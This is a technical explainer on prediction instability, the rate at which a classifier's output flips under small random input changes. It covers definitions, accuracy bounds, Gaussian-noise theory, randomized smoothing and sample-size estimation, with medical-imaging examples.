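# Prediction instability: how often a model's output changes under small random changes to its input

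## What prediction instability measures

Prediction instability is the probability that a trained machine-learning model gives different outputs for an input and a slightly, randomly altered copy of it. When it is low, small disturbances such as file compression or slight sensor noise rarely change the output. This matters most when someone acts on a single output, as in medical diagnosis, where this sense of the term comes from. Antony, Kakileti and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, sent public chest X-rays through WhatsApp and ran the same diagnostic models on each original and on the copy that arrived. In one pair they print, the two images look the same to the eye, but ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network that they had trained to detect COVID-19, predicted "positive" for the original and "negative"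 for the copy.

The patient and the network were the same in both cases, and the answer changed only because WhatsApp had compressed the file. Since only two answers are possible, exactly one of them is wrong, but we can't tell which from the change of answer (a flip) alone.

### From a score to a prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed set, here "positive" or "negative". Most classifiers first compute a score, which people often read as the probability of the class, and then use a simple rule to turn the score into a label. With two classes, the rule is usually a decision threshold. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) uses the standard form, in which the decision for a patient x with estimated risk f(x) and a threshold τ is 1 if f(x) ≥ τ and 0 otherwise. With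 many classes, the rule is to take the class with the highest score. The prediction is the final label, not the score.

The rule discards information about how far the score moved. With a threshold of 0.5, prediction instability counts a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 as a flip but does not count a drop from 0.95 to 0.55, even though most of the apparent confidence has gone. The second case does occur in practice. In experiments on vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that the margin (the gap between the leading answer's score and the runner-up's) kept shrinking as random noise increased, even for pictures whose answer did not flip.

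The margin also limits which inputs can flip at all. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives a short proof that needs no assumption about the classifier. Write γ for the margin on the original input, and suppose that after the alteration some class j has caught up with the original winner. Before the alteration, j trailed by at least γ. To close that gap the winner's score must fall, or j's score must rise, or both, and the two movements together must come to at least γ:

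γ ≤ |change in the winner's score| + |change in j's score|

An input with scores of 0.80 and 0.20 has a margin of 0.60, so its prediction cannot flip unless the two scores change by a combined total of at least 0.60. This follows from arithmetic, so according to the paper, checking the inequality on measured pairs cannot count as evidence for it. How far real alterations move a real model's scores has to be measured.

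### The definition

Antony and colleagues define the instability of a model M as

PIP(M) = Prob( y(x; M) ≠ y(R(x); M) )

where PIP abbreviates "prediction instability problem" and the symbols have these meanings:

- M is the trained model, a function from possible inputs to labels.
- x is an input, such as an original X-ray.
- R is a random perturbation, meaning a small change to the input, and R(x) is the altered copy.
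- y(x; M) is the label that M outputs for x. Many textbooks reserve the letter y for the correct answer, but here it stands for the model's output.

Antony and colleagues define instability in words as disagreement between the prediction on the perturbed instance and the prediction on the "true instance", where "true" means unaltered. The formula doesn't use the correct diagnosis, so anyone with the model and a set of pairs can estimate instability without paying a radiologist to label the images. The drawback is that a model that outputs "negative" for every X-ray has an instability of zero.

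In the formula, the input x and the perturbation R are random. The input comes from some population, such as the X-rays that a group of rural clinics sends in during a year. The perturbation comes from a perturbation distribution, which defines how the input changes, for example by Gaussian noise of a stated size or by a one-pixel shift in a random direction. The model's weights and threshold stay fixed. The formula also covers the special case where R is not random, as when an app compresses a given file the same way every time. The probability is then over the inputs alone.

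For a single input x, the per-input flip rate p(x) is the share of random perturbations that change the model's prediction. Prediction instability is the average of p(x) over the population. An instability of 10% can describe a model whose prediction flips one time in ten on every input, or one whose prediction always flips on a tenth of the inputs and never on the rest. A clinic could largely fix the first model by running several perturbed copies of each image and taking the majority answer. With the second, the majority answer would still be the flipped one for the unstable tenth of images.

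A percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows the population and the perturbation distribution behind it. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) includes both in its definition of "perturbation robustness". This is the probability that f(ε(x)) = f(x), where x is drawn from a data distribution and ε from a set of perturbations whose frequencies should approximate those in the real world. Instability, as Antony and colleagues use the term, is one minus this probability. Hendrycks and Dietterich also distinguish perturbation robustness from adversarial robustness, which concerns the worst small change that a search tailored to the particular classifier can find. Instability is an average over changes chosen without regard to the classifier.

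### When a flip is a fault

A flip shows that the model made an error only if the correct answer is the same for the original and the copy. The formula counts every flip, whether or not the correct answer changed. If a perturbation changes the correct answer for 3% of inputs, a perfect classifier would have an instability of 3%, and a classifier with an instability of zero would be wrong on at least one of the two inputs in each of those cases.

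Shifting a photograph by one pixel meets the condition about as well as any change can. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, gave image classifiers pairs of pictures that differed by a one-pixel shift or rescaling. They inspected the pairs and judged that a human could not perceive the difference and could recognise the objects equally well in both. They note two weaknesses in one of their procedures, which cuts a random square out of the photograph and then moves the square by a pixel. The cut can remove something a viewer would need to recognise the object, and the two squares differ slightly at their borders.

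Reducing the resolution of a chest X-ray until a small lung nodule disappears does not meet the condition. Although the patient's diagnosis is the same, no reader could find the nodule in the copy. A change of answer then reflects lost evidence, and we learn little about the model from it. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* excludes nodule detection for cancer screening from the intended use of its software because the task needs high-resolution images.

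WhatsApp compression can affect a diagnosis or leave it unchanged, depending on the question. *Teleradiology and technology innovations in radiology* (Chandramohan, Krothapalli and colleagues, 2023), a review of remote image reading in India, describes a comparison, with a sample of 400, between chest X-rays on a hospital display system and on WhatsApp. Two experienced readers agreed well across the two displays on normal lungs, pneumonia and tuberculosis, but agreed little on diagnoses that depend on subtle findings, including cancer and fluid around the lungs. Fracture diagnoses seem to change little on WhatsApp. *The use of communication applications in orthopaedics* collects four studies in which readers diagnosed fractures both ways. Each reader's agreement with their own diagnoses, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce), was between 0.86 and 0.94.

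So the assumption needs checking for each diagnosis, not just once per app. Of the conditions in the Indian comparison, pneumonia is probably the nearest to COVID-19. Antony and colleagues also cite work in which smartphone-captured images sent over WhatsApp supported about the same diagnostic accuracy as hospital displays. This evidence makes it plausible that most of a COVID-19 classifier's flips come from faults in the classifier, though it doesn't establish that for any particular X-ray.

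### Equal accuracy, different answers

Prediction instability counts changes in output that comparing accuracy before and after the perturbation can miss. For example, a two-class model might correctly classify 900 of 1,000 images and 900 of their perturbed copies. If 50 images go from right to wrong and another 50 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 100 predictions changed.

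| | Copy classified correctly | Copy classified wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classified correctly | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Original classified wrongly | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 90% both times because the 50 images that change from right to wrong cancel out the 50 that change from wrong to right. Instability is the sum of these two groups, which is 100 images out of 1,000, or 10%. The 50 images that the model gets wrong both times do not flip, because a two-class task has only one wrong answer. With more classes, a prediction can flip from one wrong answer to another, as when a model labels a photograph of a dog "wolf" and the perturbed copy "fox".

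The 50 gains make up for the 50 losses in the totals of a screening programme. But a doctor who receives one report does not know which cell of the table the patient is in, and for one patient in ten the report depends on whether the file was perturbed. The doctor would want to know this, and the average does not show it.

The same pattern appears in real data. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, saved the same raw phone photographs as JPEG files at three quality settings and ran the same MobileNetV2 classifier on all of them. Accuracy was 54.0% at the highest quality, 54.3% at the middle one and 54.5% at the lowest. Yet the classifier labeled 7.6% of the photographs correctly at one setting and incorrectly at another.

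### Other names for the quantity

Researchers arrived at this measure several times and under several names, and the definitions do not match in every detail.

- "Flip probability" is the term of Hendrycks and Dietterich. For random noise they compare each noisy image with the clean one, which agrees with the formula above. For gradual changes, such as a picture that slides sideways one pixel at a time, they compare each frame with the frame before it. The choice matters. Take a sequence of 31 frames in which the prediction changes at the second frame and then stays put. Comparison with the previous frame gives one flip in 30, and comparison with the original gives 30 in 30.
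- "Flip rate", in the same paper, is the flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a baseline. A flip rate of 50% therefore means half as many flips as AlexNet, and says nothing directly about the share of images that flip. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, keep this usage.
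- "P(top-1 change)" is the term of Azulay and Weiss for the probability that the highest-scoring class changes after a one-pixel perturbation. They report it together with the average change in the original top class's score, to rule out that the flips come only from near ties.
- "Model instability", as Cidon and colleagues use it, requires a correct answer under at least one condition and a clearly incorrect one under at least one other. It leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, on the ground that neither is plainly the worse. It also grows with the number of conditions, since a single odd result among five phones is enough to make a picture unstable.
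- "Disagreement rate" is a generic term for the share of cases on which two sets of predictions differ. The two sets may come from two versions of an input or from two models, so the name alone does not tell a reader what varied.

Corruption robustness is easy to confuse with all of these. Wang and colleagues define it as the probability that the prediction on a corrupted input is correct, averaged over kinds of corruption. In the example of 1,000 images, corruption robustness and perturbation robustness are both 90%, but the two figures cover different images. The 900 correct copies include the 50 that went from wrong to right, while the 900 unflipped pairs include the 50 that were wrong both times.

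In clinical statistics, "prediction instability" often means the change in a prediction when, in the notation above, M varies and x stays fixed. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) uses the term for the change in a person's estimated risk when researchers develop the model again from another sample of patients. Miller and Blume also keep the patient's data fixed. Their "empirical decision flip rate" is the share of pairs of retrained models that put the same patient on opposite sides of the threshold.

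## What a disagreement rate implies about accuracy and worst-case robustness

Measuring prediction instability doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but the result still limits how accurate the model can be. If a perturbation doesn't change the correct answer but does change the model's output, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

### Bounds from the two error rates

Let e be the model's error rate on the original inputs and e′ its error rate on the perturbed copies. Each pair of an original and its copy in which the model gets at least one wrong belongs to one of four groups, whose shares of all pairs are a, b, c and s.

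| Share | Original | Copy | Flip? | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | right | wrong | yes | lowers it |
| b | wrong | right | yes | raises it |
| c | wrong | wrong, different answer | yes | none |
| s | wrong | wrong, same answer | no | none |

Instability is a + b + c. The error rates are e = b + c + s and e′ = a + c + s. Subtraction gives e′ − e = a − b, and since a + b + c is at least as large as the gap between a and b, instability is at least |e − e′|. Addition gives e + e′ = a + b + 2c + 2s, which is at least a + b + c. Together:

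|e − e′| ≤ instability ≤ e + e′

If a two-class model is wrong on 6% of original inputs and 10% of their perturbed copies, its instability must be between 4% and 16%. It is 4% if every changed prediction goes from right to wrong, and 16% if the model is never wrong on both an input and its copy.

The range of possible instability is narrow only when both error rates are low. In the JPEG experiment of Cidon and colleagues, accuracy was 54.0% at one quality setting and 54.5% at another, so the bounds allow any instability from 0.5% to 91.5%. The instability of a model this inaccurate can be determined only by counting the flips.

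The upper bound on instability is more useful as a lower bound on error. Since e + e′ is at least the instability, the average of the two error rates is at least half of it. If a clinic finds that 10% of predictions flip on unlabeled X-rays, the model must be wrong on at least 5% of the images, counting originals and copies together. The clinic can't tell which images those are, and the true error rate could be far higher, because the pairs in group s never flip.

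Accuracy before and after the perturbation differs by a − b, so gains cancel losses, as in the earlier example of 1,000 images, and changes from one wrong answer to another have no effect. Some formal definitions of robustness also fail to count these changes. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) collects definitions from international standards, several of which describe robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its level of performance. It also summarises a review of machine-learning testing that defines robustness by the difference in correctness between the perturbed and unperturbed system. If performance means accuracy, a model with a = b = 5% is perfectly robust under both definitions, even though it changes its answer on at least 10% of inputs.

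With two classes, c is zero, and the published instability and error rates determine the whole table: a = (instability + e′ − e)/2 and b = (instability − e′ + e)/2. If the model with error rates of 6% and 10% has an instability of 8%, then 6% of pairs went from right to wrong, 2% went from wrong to right, and the model got 4% wrong both times.

### Models that never flip

A model that labels every X-ray "healthy" never changes its output, and if 2% of the people screened are ill, it is also 98% accurate, even though it misses every ill person. Instability should therefore be reported alongside accuracy. When one class is rare, overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure, but sensitivity, the share of ill people the model detects, shows it because it is zero here.

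A real model can be made more stable without becoming more accurate. A developer who raises the decision threshold until few scores fall near it can reduce the number of flips, but the model will miss more patients. A model can also be consistently wrong because of something the perturbation doesn't change. If it had learned to rely on one hospital's text label in the corner of the film, and compression left that label legible, it would make the same mistake on the compressed copy. Lower instability is therefore a reason to prefer one model over another only when their accuracy is about the same.

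### A linear classifier under Gaussian noise

The bounds above come from counting and hold for any model. Predicting the flip rate itself takes assumptions about the classifier and the noise. The simplest useful case is a linear classifier with two classes. Treat an image as a list x of d numbers, one for each pixel value. The classifier multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results to get w·x, and answers "positive" if the sum exceeds a threshold t. The inputs with w·x = t form a flat surface, the decision boundary, and the distance from x to that surface is

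m = |w·x − t| / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.

1. Movement parallel to the boundary leaves w·x unchanged, so only the component of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause a flip.
2. That component is a single Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has.
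3. The prediction flips when this number exceeds m. The probability of that is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z.

The prediction flips 15.9% of the time for an input 1σ from the boundary, 2.3% at 2σ, and 0.13% at 3σ. The flip rate is highest, at 50%, for an input exactly on the boundary.

Because the flip rate falls so steeply with distance from the boundary, small differences in the test conditions have large effects. Tripling the noise on an input that used to lie 3σ away raises its flip rate more than a hundredfold. The average instability over a population depends mostly on how many inputs lie near the boundary. If half the inputs lie at 1σ and half at 3σ, instability is 8.0%, and nearly all of the flips come from the closer half. If every input lies at 2σ, the average distance is the same but instability is 2.3%.

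The formula can also be inverted to calculate distance from a flip rate. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) write it as distance = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the error rate in noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. With two classes, the error rate equals the flip rate for an image that the model classifies correctly. If σ = 0.1 and the error rate is 1%, the boundary is about 0.23 away.

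Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked how accurate the formula is for them. For each test image, they compared the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies with the distance to the nearest error an automated search could find. Most images lay close to the linear prediction for several networks trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNet (large ones). The network that deviated most had been trained to resist such searches, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

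The formula can still be badly wrong for a single image. Ford and colleagues added noise at σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and an ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A search for that label found an error at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

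### Random and worst-case changes

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number gives a total change of length about σ√d, or 388σ. If σ equals m, the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the noise is about 388 times as long as that distance. It still flips a linear classifier's prediction only 15.9% of the time, because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary affects the prediction. Someone who knows the weights can flip the same prediction with a change barely longer than m by moving the image straight towards the boundary.

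Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived the same factor using a different method. They measure the shortest distance an input must move along a random line, in either direction, before its label changes. For a linear classifier, they prove that this distance is, with high probability, √d times the distance to the boundary, up to a constant. They put √d at about 400 for ImageNet. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard also derived the factor for linear classifiers.

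Their procedure finds flips more often than the calculation above because it tries both directions along each random line. At a length of 388m, 15.9% of lines produce a flip in one direction and another 15.9% in the other, for a total of about 32%. Half of all lines produce a flip within about 575m. In both procedures, the length needed for a given chance of a flip grows as √d.

The result carries over to neural networks if the decision boundary is flat enough around the input. Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices through the boundaries of three networks and found them nearly flat, except where the regions of several classes meet. They also tested partly random changes by searching for the shortest label-changing perturbation within a randomly chosen set of k dimensions. The predicted length is √(d/k) times the distance to the boundary. For four networks, with k ranging from d down to d/100,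 the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction. A search confined to one per cent of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to see. The smallest k tested was far above 1, the case of a single random direction, so these averages support the full factor of √d only indirectly.

The √d factor also assumes that the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) show that how far correlated noise must be scaled up before the label changes with a given probability depends on how much of it lies along the classifier's weights w. If all of the noise lies along w, the factor is about 1, and random noise is roughly as damaging as an attack. Their theorem does not cover blur and file compression, which are not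 Gaussian noise, but these also change neighbouring pixels together, so the full protection of high dimension may not extend to them.

If a model has a noticeable flip rate in Gaussian noise, at least half of its noisy inputs have a worst-case flip nearby. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how closely a region of given probability must approach the rest of a Gaussian distribution. Ford and colleagues apply it to the region where a model errs, but it holds for any region, including the one where the label differs from the label of the original input. If a fraction p of noisy copies flips, with p below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of a point that has flipped. With p = 1% and σ = 0.1, this distance is 0.23 for any model. On CIFAR-10 images, the noise itself has a length of about 5.54, more than 20 times as much.

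A low disagreement rate does not guarantee worst-case robustness. If a linear classifier flips on one noisy copy in a million, the boundary is 4.75σ from the input, which for a 224 × 224 RGB image is about 1/82 of the typical length of the noise. A nonlinear classifier's boundary can be even closer, because a region with a different label right beside the input may be too thin for random noise to hit.

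### Probabilistic robustness

Researchers who study random perturbations often report one minus the flip rate. For a single input, Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls this probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random perturbation within a stated distance leaves the model's label unchanged. Its average over the population, which some papers call total statistical robustness, is one minus prediction instability for the same perturbations.

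*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) instead proposes the term for a property of the model's scores. Among pairs of nearby inputs drawn from the population, the scores must, with high probability, differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. A model can meet this requirement and still change its predicted label if its scores are near the threshold, and it can fail the requirement without changing the label if its scores change sharply but stay on one side.

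*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes its measure as the probability that the prediction remains unchanged, but its formula counts perturbed copies that receive the correct label. The two agree when the model classified the original input correctly. When a two-class model got the original input wrong, they are opposites, because a perturbed copy is classified correctly only if the prediction changes.

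Averaged over the population, the comparison with the correct label gives 1 − e′, the accuracy on the copies, and the comparison with the original prediction gives 1 − (a + b + c). The first minus the second is b − s, so they are equal when the model corrects as many errors as it repeats. They were equal, at 90%, in the example of 1,000 images, where the model corrected 50 errors and repeated 50. For the model with error rates of 6% and 10% and an instability of 8%, they are 90% and 92%. A study that starts only from correctly classified originals avoids the ambiguity, since b, c and s are then zero.

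Comparing the perturbed output with the correct label instead of the original output has the advantage that a constant classifier no longer gets a perfect score. But the result also includes errors the model made before the perturbation. A model with 80% accuracy whose output never changes scores 80%, and a reader could easily attribute the 20% of errors to the noise.

### Which kind of robustness to test

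The argument for the probabilistic measure concerns settings without an attacker. WhatsApp, for example, does not choose its compression to mislead a particular network. Mangal and colleagues argue that in such settings, perturbations of the same size are not equally likely, and a failure on a very unlikely one may be acceptable. They also object that "global" robustness, which requires the same label for every pair of inputs closer than some distance δ, is too strong for practical networks. In fact, it is too strong for any useful classifier. Any two images can be connected by blending one into the other in steps shorter than δ. If the label cannot change at any step, the two images must have the same label, so only a constant classifier meets the requirement.

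Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, add that a worst-case test establishes only whether a violation exists. After finding one counterexample, a manufacturer of self-driving cars still wouldn't know whether failures are common or extremely rare. They propose using the probability of a violation under a stated distribution of inputs, which the manufacturer can compare with an acceptable level of risk in a safety case. A probability of exactly zero corresponds to what formal verification tries to prove.

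Training a model to withstand every perturbation within a limit tends to lower its accuracy on unaltered inputs. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all (probabilistic robustness) eases this trade-off. In the high-dimensional settings it analyses, a probabilistically robust classifier can be as accurate on unaltered inputs as the best possible classifier, but an adversarially robust one cannot.

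Worst-case testing is mainly for settings where someone has a motive to cause an error. Zhao assigns it to malicious settings and security studies. An attacker can study the model and choose a perturbation that random noise would almost never produce. Low instability measured on WhatsApp copies would therefore not show that the model is safe from someone who edits an X-ray to support a false insurance claim.

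A second reason to test the worst case, even without an attacker, is that every probabilistic figure depends on the perturbation distribution, and nobody knows exactly what next year's phones and apps will do to an image. If no perturbation within a radius can flip a prediction, the flip rate is zero for every distribution confined to that radius. Some measures fall between the average and the worst case, such as Conditional Value-at-Risk, which Zhao lists and which averages over only the worst share of perturbations.

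For images that pass through ordinary phones and apps, the probabilistic measure seems the right main test, because it estimates how often users will encounter the problem. It doesn't establish whether a model is secure against deliberately chosen changes, although robustness to random changes and worst-case robustness tend to improve together. When Ford and colleagues compared training methods, training on noisy images and training on worst-case images each improved both.

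### A worst-case guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing turns stability under random noise into a guarantee against worst-case changes, but for a different classifier from the one that someone started with. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, begin with any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g takes an input x, adds Gaussian noise many times, runs f on every noisy copy, and returns the label that f gives most often. Write p_A for the probability that f gives this top label to a noisy copy. If p_A is above one half, no change to x shorter than

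R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the label that g returns. With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58.

The proof rests on the linear case. When x shifts by δ, its noisy copies shift with it, and f may give the top label less often. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers with the same p_A at x, the one that would lose the most from this shift is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the share of copies with the top label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If f is linear, then g and f are identical and R is the true distance to the boundary, which agrees with the flip-rate formula.

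When f is a neural network, the guarantee covers only g, so a hospital that measures a low flip rate but keeps using f has no certificate. Suppose f labels an X-ray "positive" and gives the same label to 99% of its noisy copies. Its per-input flip rate is 1%, but there may still be an image at a distance of 0.05 that f labels "negative". The guarantee rules this out for g, because g takes a vote over noisy copies and a small region of "negative" images cannot change the result. f may even disagree with g on the unaltered X-ray.

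Using g instead has drawbacks. The network must learn to classify noisy images, since ordinary training doesn't include any, and heavy noise destroys detail. With a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues report a standard accuracy of 67%. The smoothed classifier was both correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 for 49% of images. Raising σ to 1.00 allowed certificates out to a radius of 3.0, but for only 12% of images, and standard accuracy fell to 44%. Because they cannot compute p_A exactly for a neural network, they use a cautious lower estimate from 100,000 noisy copies, which took 110 seconds per image. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the procedure gave no answer for 12% of images.

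A certificate guarantees that the label is constant, but the label may still be wrong. A classifier that always outputs "healthy" has a p_A of 1 and an infinite radius. Cohen and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, which counts an image only if its label is both certified and correct.

The radius limits the total length of the change, which doesn't suit many everyday perturbations. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, changing nine values by 0.2 each gives a length of 0.6, which is outside the radius of 0.58. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change thousands of values along its edges, though a viewer wouldn't notice. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later methods that use other noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes, and results showing limits on what smoothing can achieve.

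## Estimating the rate from a finite sample

Nobody can run a model on every input with every possible perturbation, so a study has to estimate prediction instability from a sample. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Draw inputs at random from the population in which people will use the model.
2. Choose a perturbation distribution and record it in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including the kind of change, its size and the stage of processing at which it enters. Shrinking an image to the network's input size, for instance, averages out part of any noise added beforehand.
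3. Draw one perturbation for each input and run the model on the original and the copy, with the same weights, threshold and preprocessing.
4. Count the pairs whose labels differ and divide by the number of pairs.
5. Attach an interval that shows how far the luck of the draw could have moved the estimate.

### Intervals and comparisons

If k of n independent pairs flip, the estimated flip rate is p̂ = k/n, with a standard error of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For example, a flip rate of 7.5% on 6,562 pairs, the size of the WhatsApp dataset, is about 492 flips. The standard error is then 0.33 percentage points, and the interval runs from 6.9% to 8.1%. This interval is calculated here from the flip rate and the number of pairs, and does not appear in the WhatsApp study.

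The calculation assumes the images are independent, which is false if some patients contribute several. Two X-rays of one patient show the same anatomy and often come from the same machine, so if the prediction flips on one, it is more likely to flip on the other. With m images per patient, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between flips in two images of the same patient. With four images per patient and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 2.5 and the interval widens to 6.5%–8.5%. If ρ is unknown, an analyst can resample whole patients with replacement a few thousand times, recompute the rate each time, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

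The standard-error formula also breaks down when flips are few. For 2 flips in 1,000 pairs, it gives an interval that starts below zero, while an exact binomial interval runs from 0.02% to 0.72%. For no flips, it gives an interval of zero width, even though the true rate may be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no flips in 1,000 pairs is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% at p = 0.3%, so a higher rate would make that result unlikely. In general, zero flips in n pairs is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3/n.

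Two models should be compared on the same pairs. Suppose that model A flips on 80 of 1,000 pairs and model B on 60, and that 40 of these pairs flip for both. Then 40 pairs flip only for A and 20 only for B. McNemar's test uses only these 60 pairs, because pairs on which both models behave the same way don't show which is more stable. It gives the probability that a fair coin would split 60 cases at least this unevenly, which is about 1%. An analyst who treated the two rates as coming from separate samples would get about 8% and might conclude that there was no difference.

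In *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to success and failure instead of flips. They asked both models to turn free-text descriptions of adnexal masses (growths in or near the ovaries) into structured reports. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 208 of 215 and GPT-4 on 214. The published odds ratio of 0.14 implies that the models differed on eight reports, seven of them in GPT-4's favour. Eight tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven 7.0% of the time, which matches the published p-value. DeepSeek-R1 did better at assigning each mass to a risk category (p < 0.001), but that comparison treats 295 masses from 215 patients as independent, so the true p-value is probably somewhat larger.

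### Several perturbations of each input

A study can also draw C perturbations for each of N inputs, which is called nested sampling. The estimate is then the average of N averages:

estimate = (1/N) Σₙ (share of the C copies of input n that flip)

The variance of the estimated rate is (V + W/C)/N, where N is the number of inputs and C is the number of perturbed copies of each. V is the variance of the flip rate p(x) across inputs, and W is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), the randomness within each input. Extra perturbations reduce only the W term. In one of the two models with an instability of 10%, every input flips one time in ten, so V is zero and ten perturbations per input reduce the variance as much as ten times as many inputs would. In the other, a tenth of the inputs always flip and the rest never do, so W is zero and extra perturbations don't reduce the variance. In either case,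 the confidence interval must be calculated with the inputs as the independent units, not the N × C copies.

One perturbation per input is often enough to estimate the average rate over a dataset. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, found this for a closely related quantity, the average loss on perturbed inputs. They explain that a small group of fragile inputs usually accounts for most of the total, so large relative errors on the stable inputs hardly matter. They add that errors on individual inputs cancel over a large dataset. Both reasons apply equally to changes in the model's output.

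Distinguishing the two 10% models takes at least two perturbations per input. Both perturbed copies flip for 1% of inputs in the model where every input has a 10% chance of flipping, and for 10% of inputs in the model where a tenth of inputs always flip.

Estimating the flip rate for one particular prediction takes many more draws. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give the example of an insurer whose model rejects an applicant. If the applicant objects, the insurer would like to show that slightly different inputs would have led to the same decision. Scher and Trügler drew 10,000 perturbations per input, which is enough to estimate a per-input flip rate of 5% to within about 0.4 percentage points. When they repeated the procedure 20 times, the correlation between the results of any two runs was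 above 0.999.

### The mean rate and the any-flip rate

Some studies try several perturbations on each input and report the share of inputs that flip at least once. This any-flip rate is usually much higher than the mean flip rate. If every input has a 5% chance of flipping on each try, the chance that it doesn't flip in ten independent tries is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, so the any-flip rate is about 40%. With a hundred tries, the same model would have an any-flip rate of 99.4%.

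There is no fixed conversion between the mean flip rate and the any-flip rate (the share of inputs that flip at least once). If 5% of the inputs always flip and the rest never do, both rates are 5%, however many tries there are. With ten independent tries per input, a mean rate of 5% is consistent with any-flip rates from 5% to 40%, and an any-flip rate of 40% is consistent with mean rates from 5% to 40%. A mean rate from one study therefore can't be compared directly with an any-flip rate from another, and neither can two any-flip rates based on different numbers of tries. Publishing the number of flips for each input would let readers compute either rate.

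The choice between the mean flip rate and the any-flip rate depends on how the model is used. The mean suits a clinic that submits each X-ray once. The any-flip rate suits uses where one changed answer among many can cause harm, such as a camera system that classifies the same obstacle in frame after frame, though successive frames are far from independent trials.

### Why plain sampling fails for rare flips

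A few thousand pairs are plenty to estimate a flip rate of several per cent, but safety engineers are often interested in far smaller rates. For example, *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) cites aviation guidance under which the most serious kind of failure should occur at most once in 10⁹ operating hours.

When the flip rate is very small, the error must be small relative to the rate, since an estimate of "one in a million, give or take one in a thousand" is useless. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, give the relative error of a single draw as √((1 − p)/p), where p is the rate. Averaging n draws divides this by √n, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p draws. For a one-in-a-million flip rate, that is 100 million draws, of which about 100 will flip. With only 100,000 draws, there is a 90% chance of seeing no flips,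 so the most likely estimate is zero. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) point to this basic problem in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*.

Importance sampling draws perturbations from a substitute distribution that causes more flips, then weights each flip to correct for the change in distribution. The weight is the perturbation's probability density under the real distribution divided by its density under the substitute distribution. For a linear classifier with Gaussian noise, the best-known choice is to centre the noise on the point of the decision boundary nearest the input. Half of the draws then flip the output, and estimating a one-in-a-million rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 540 draws.

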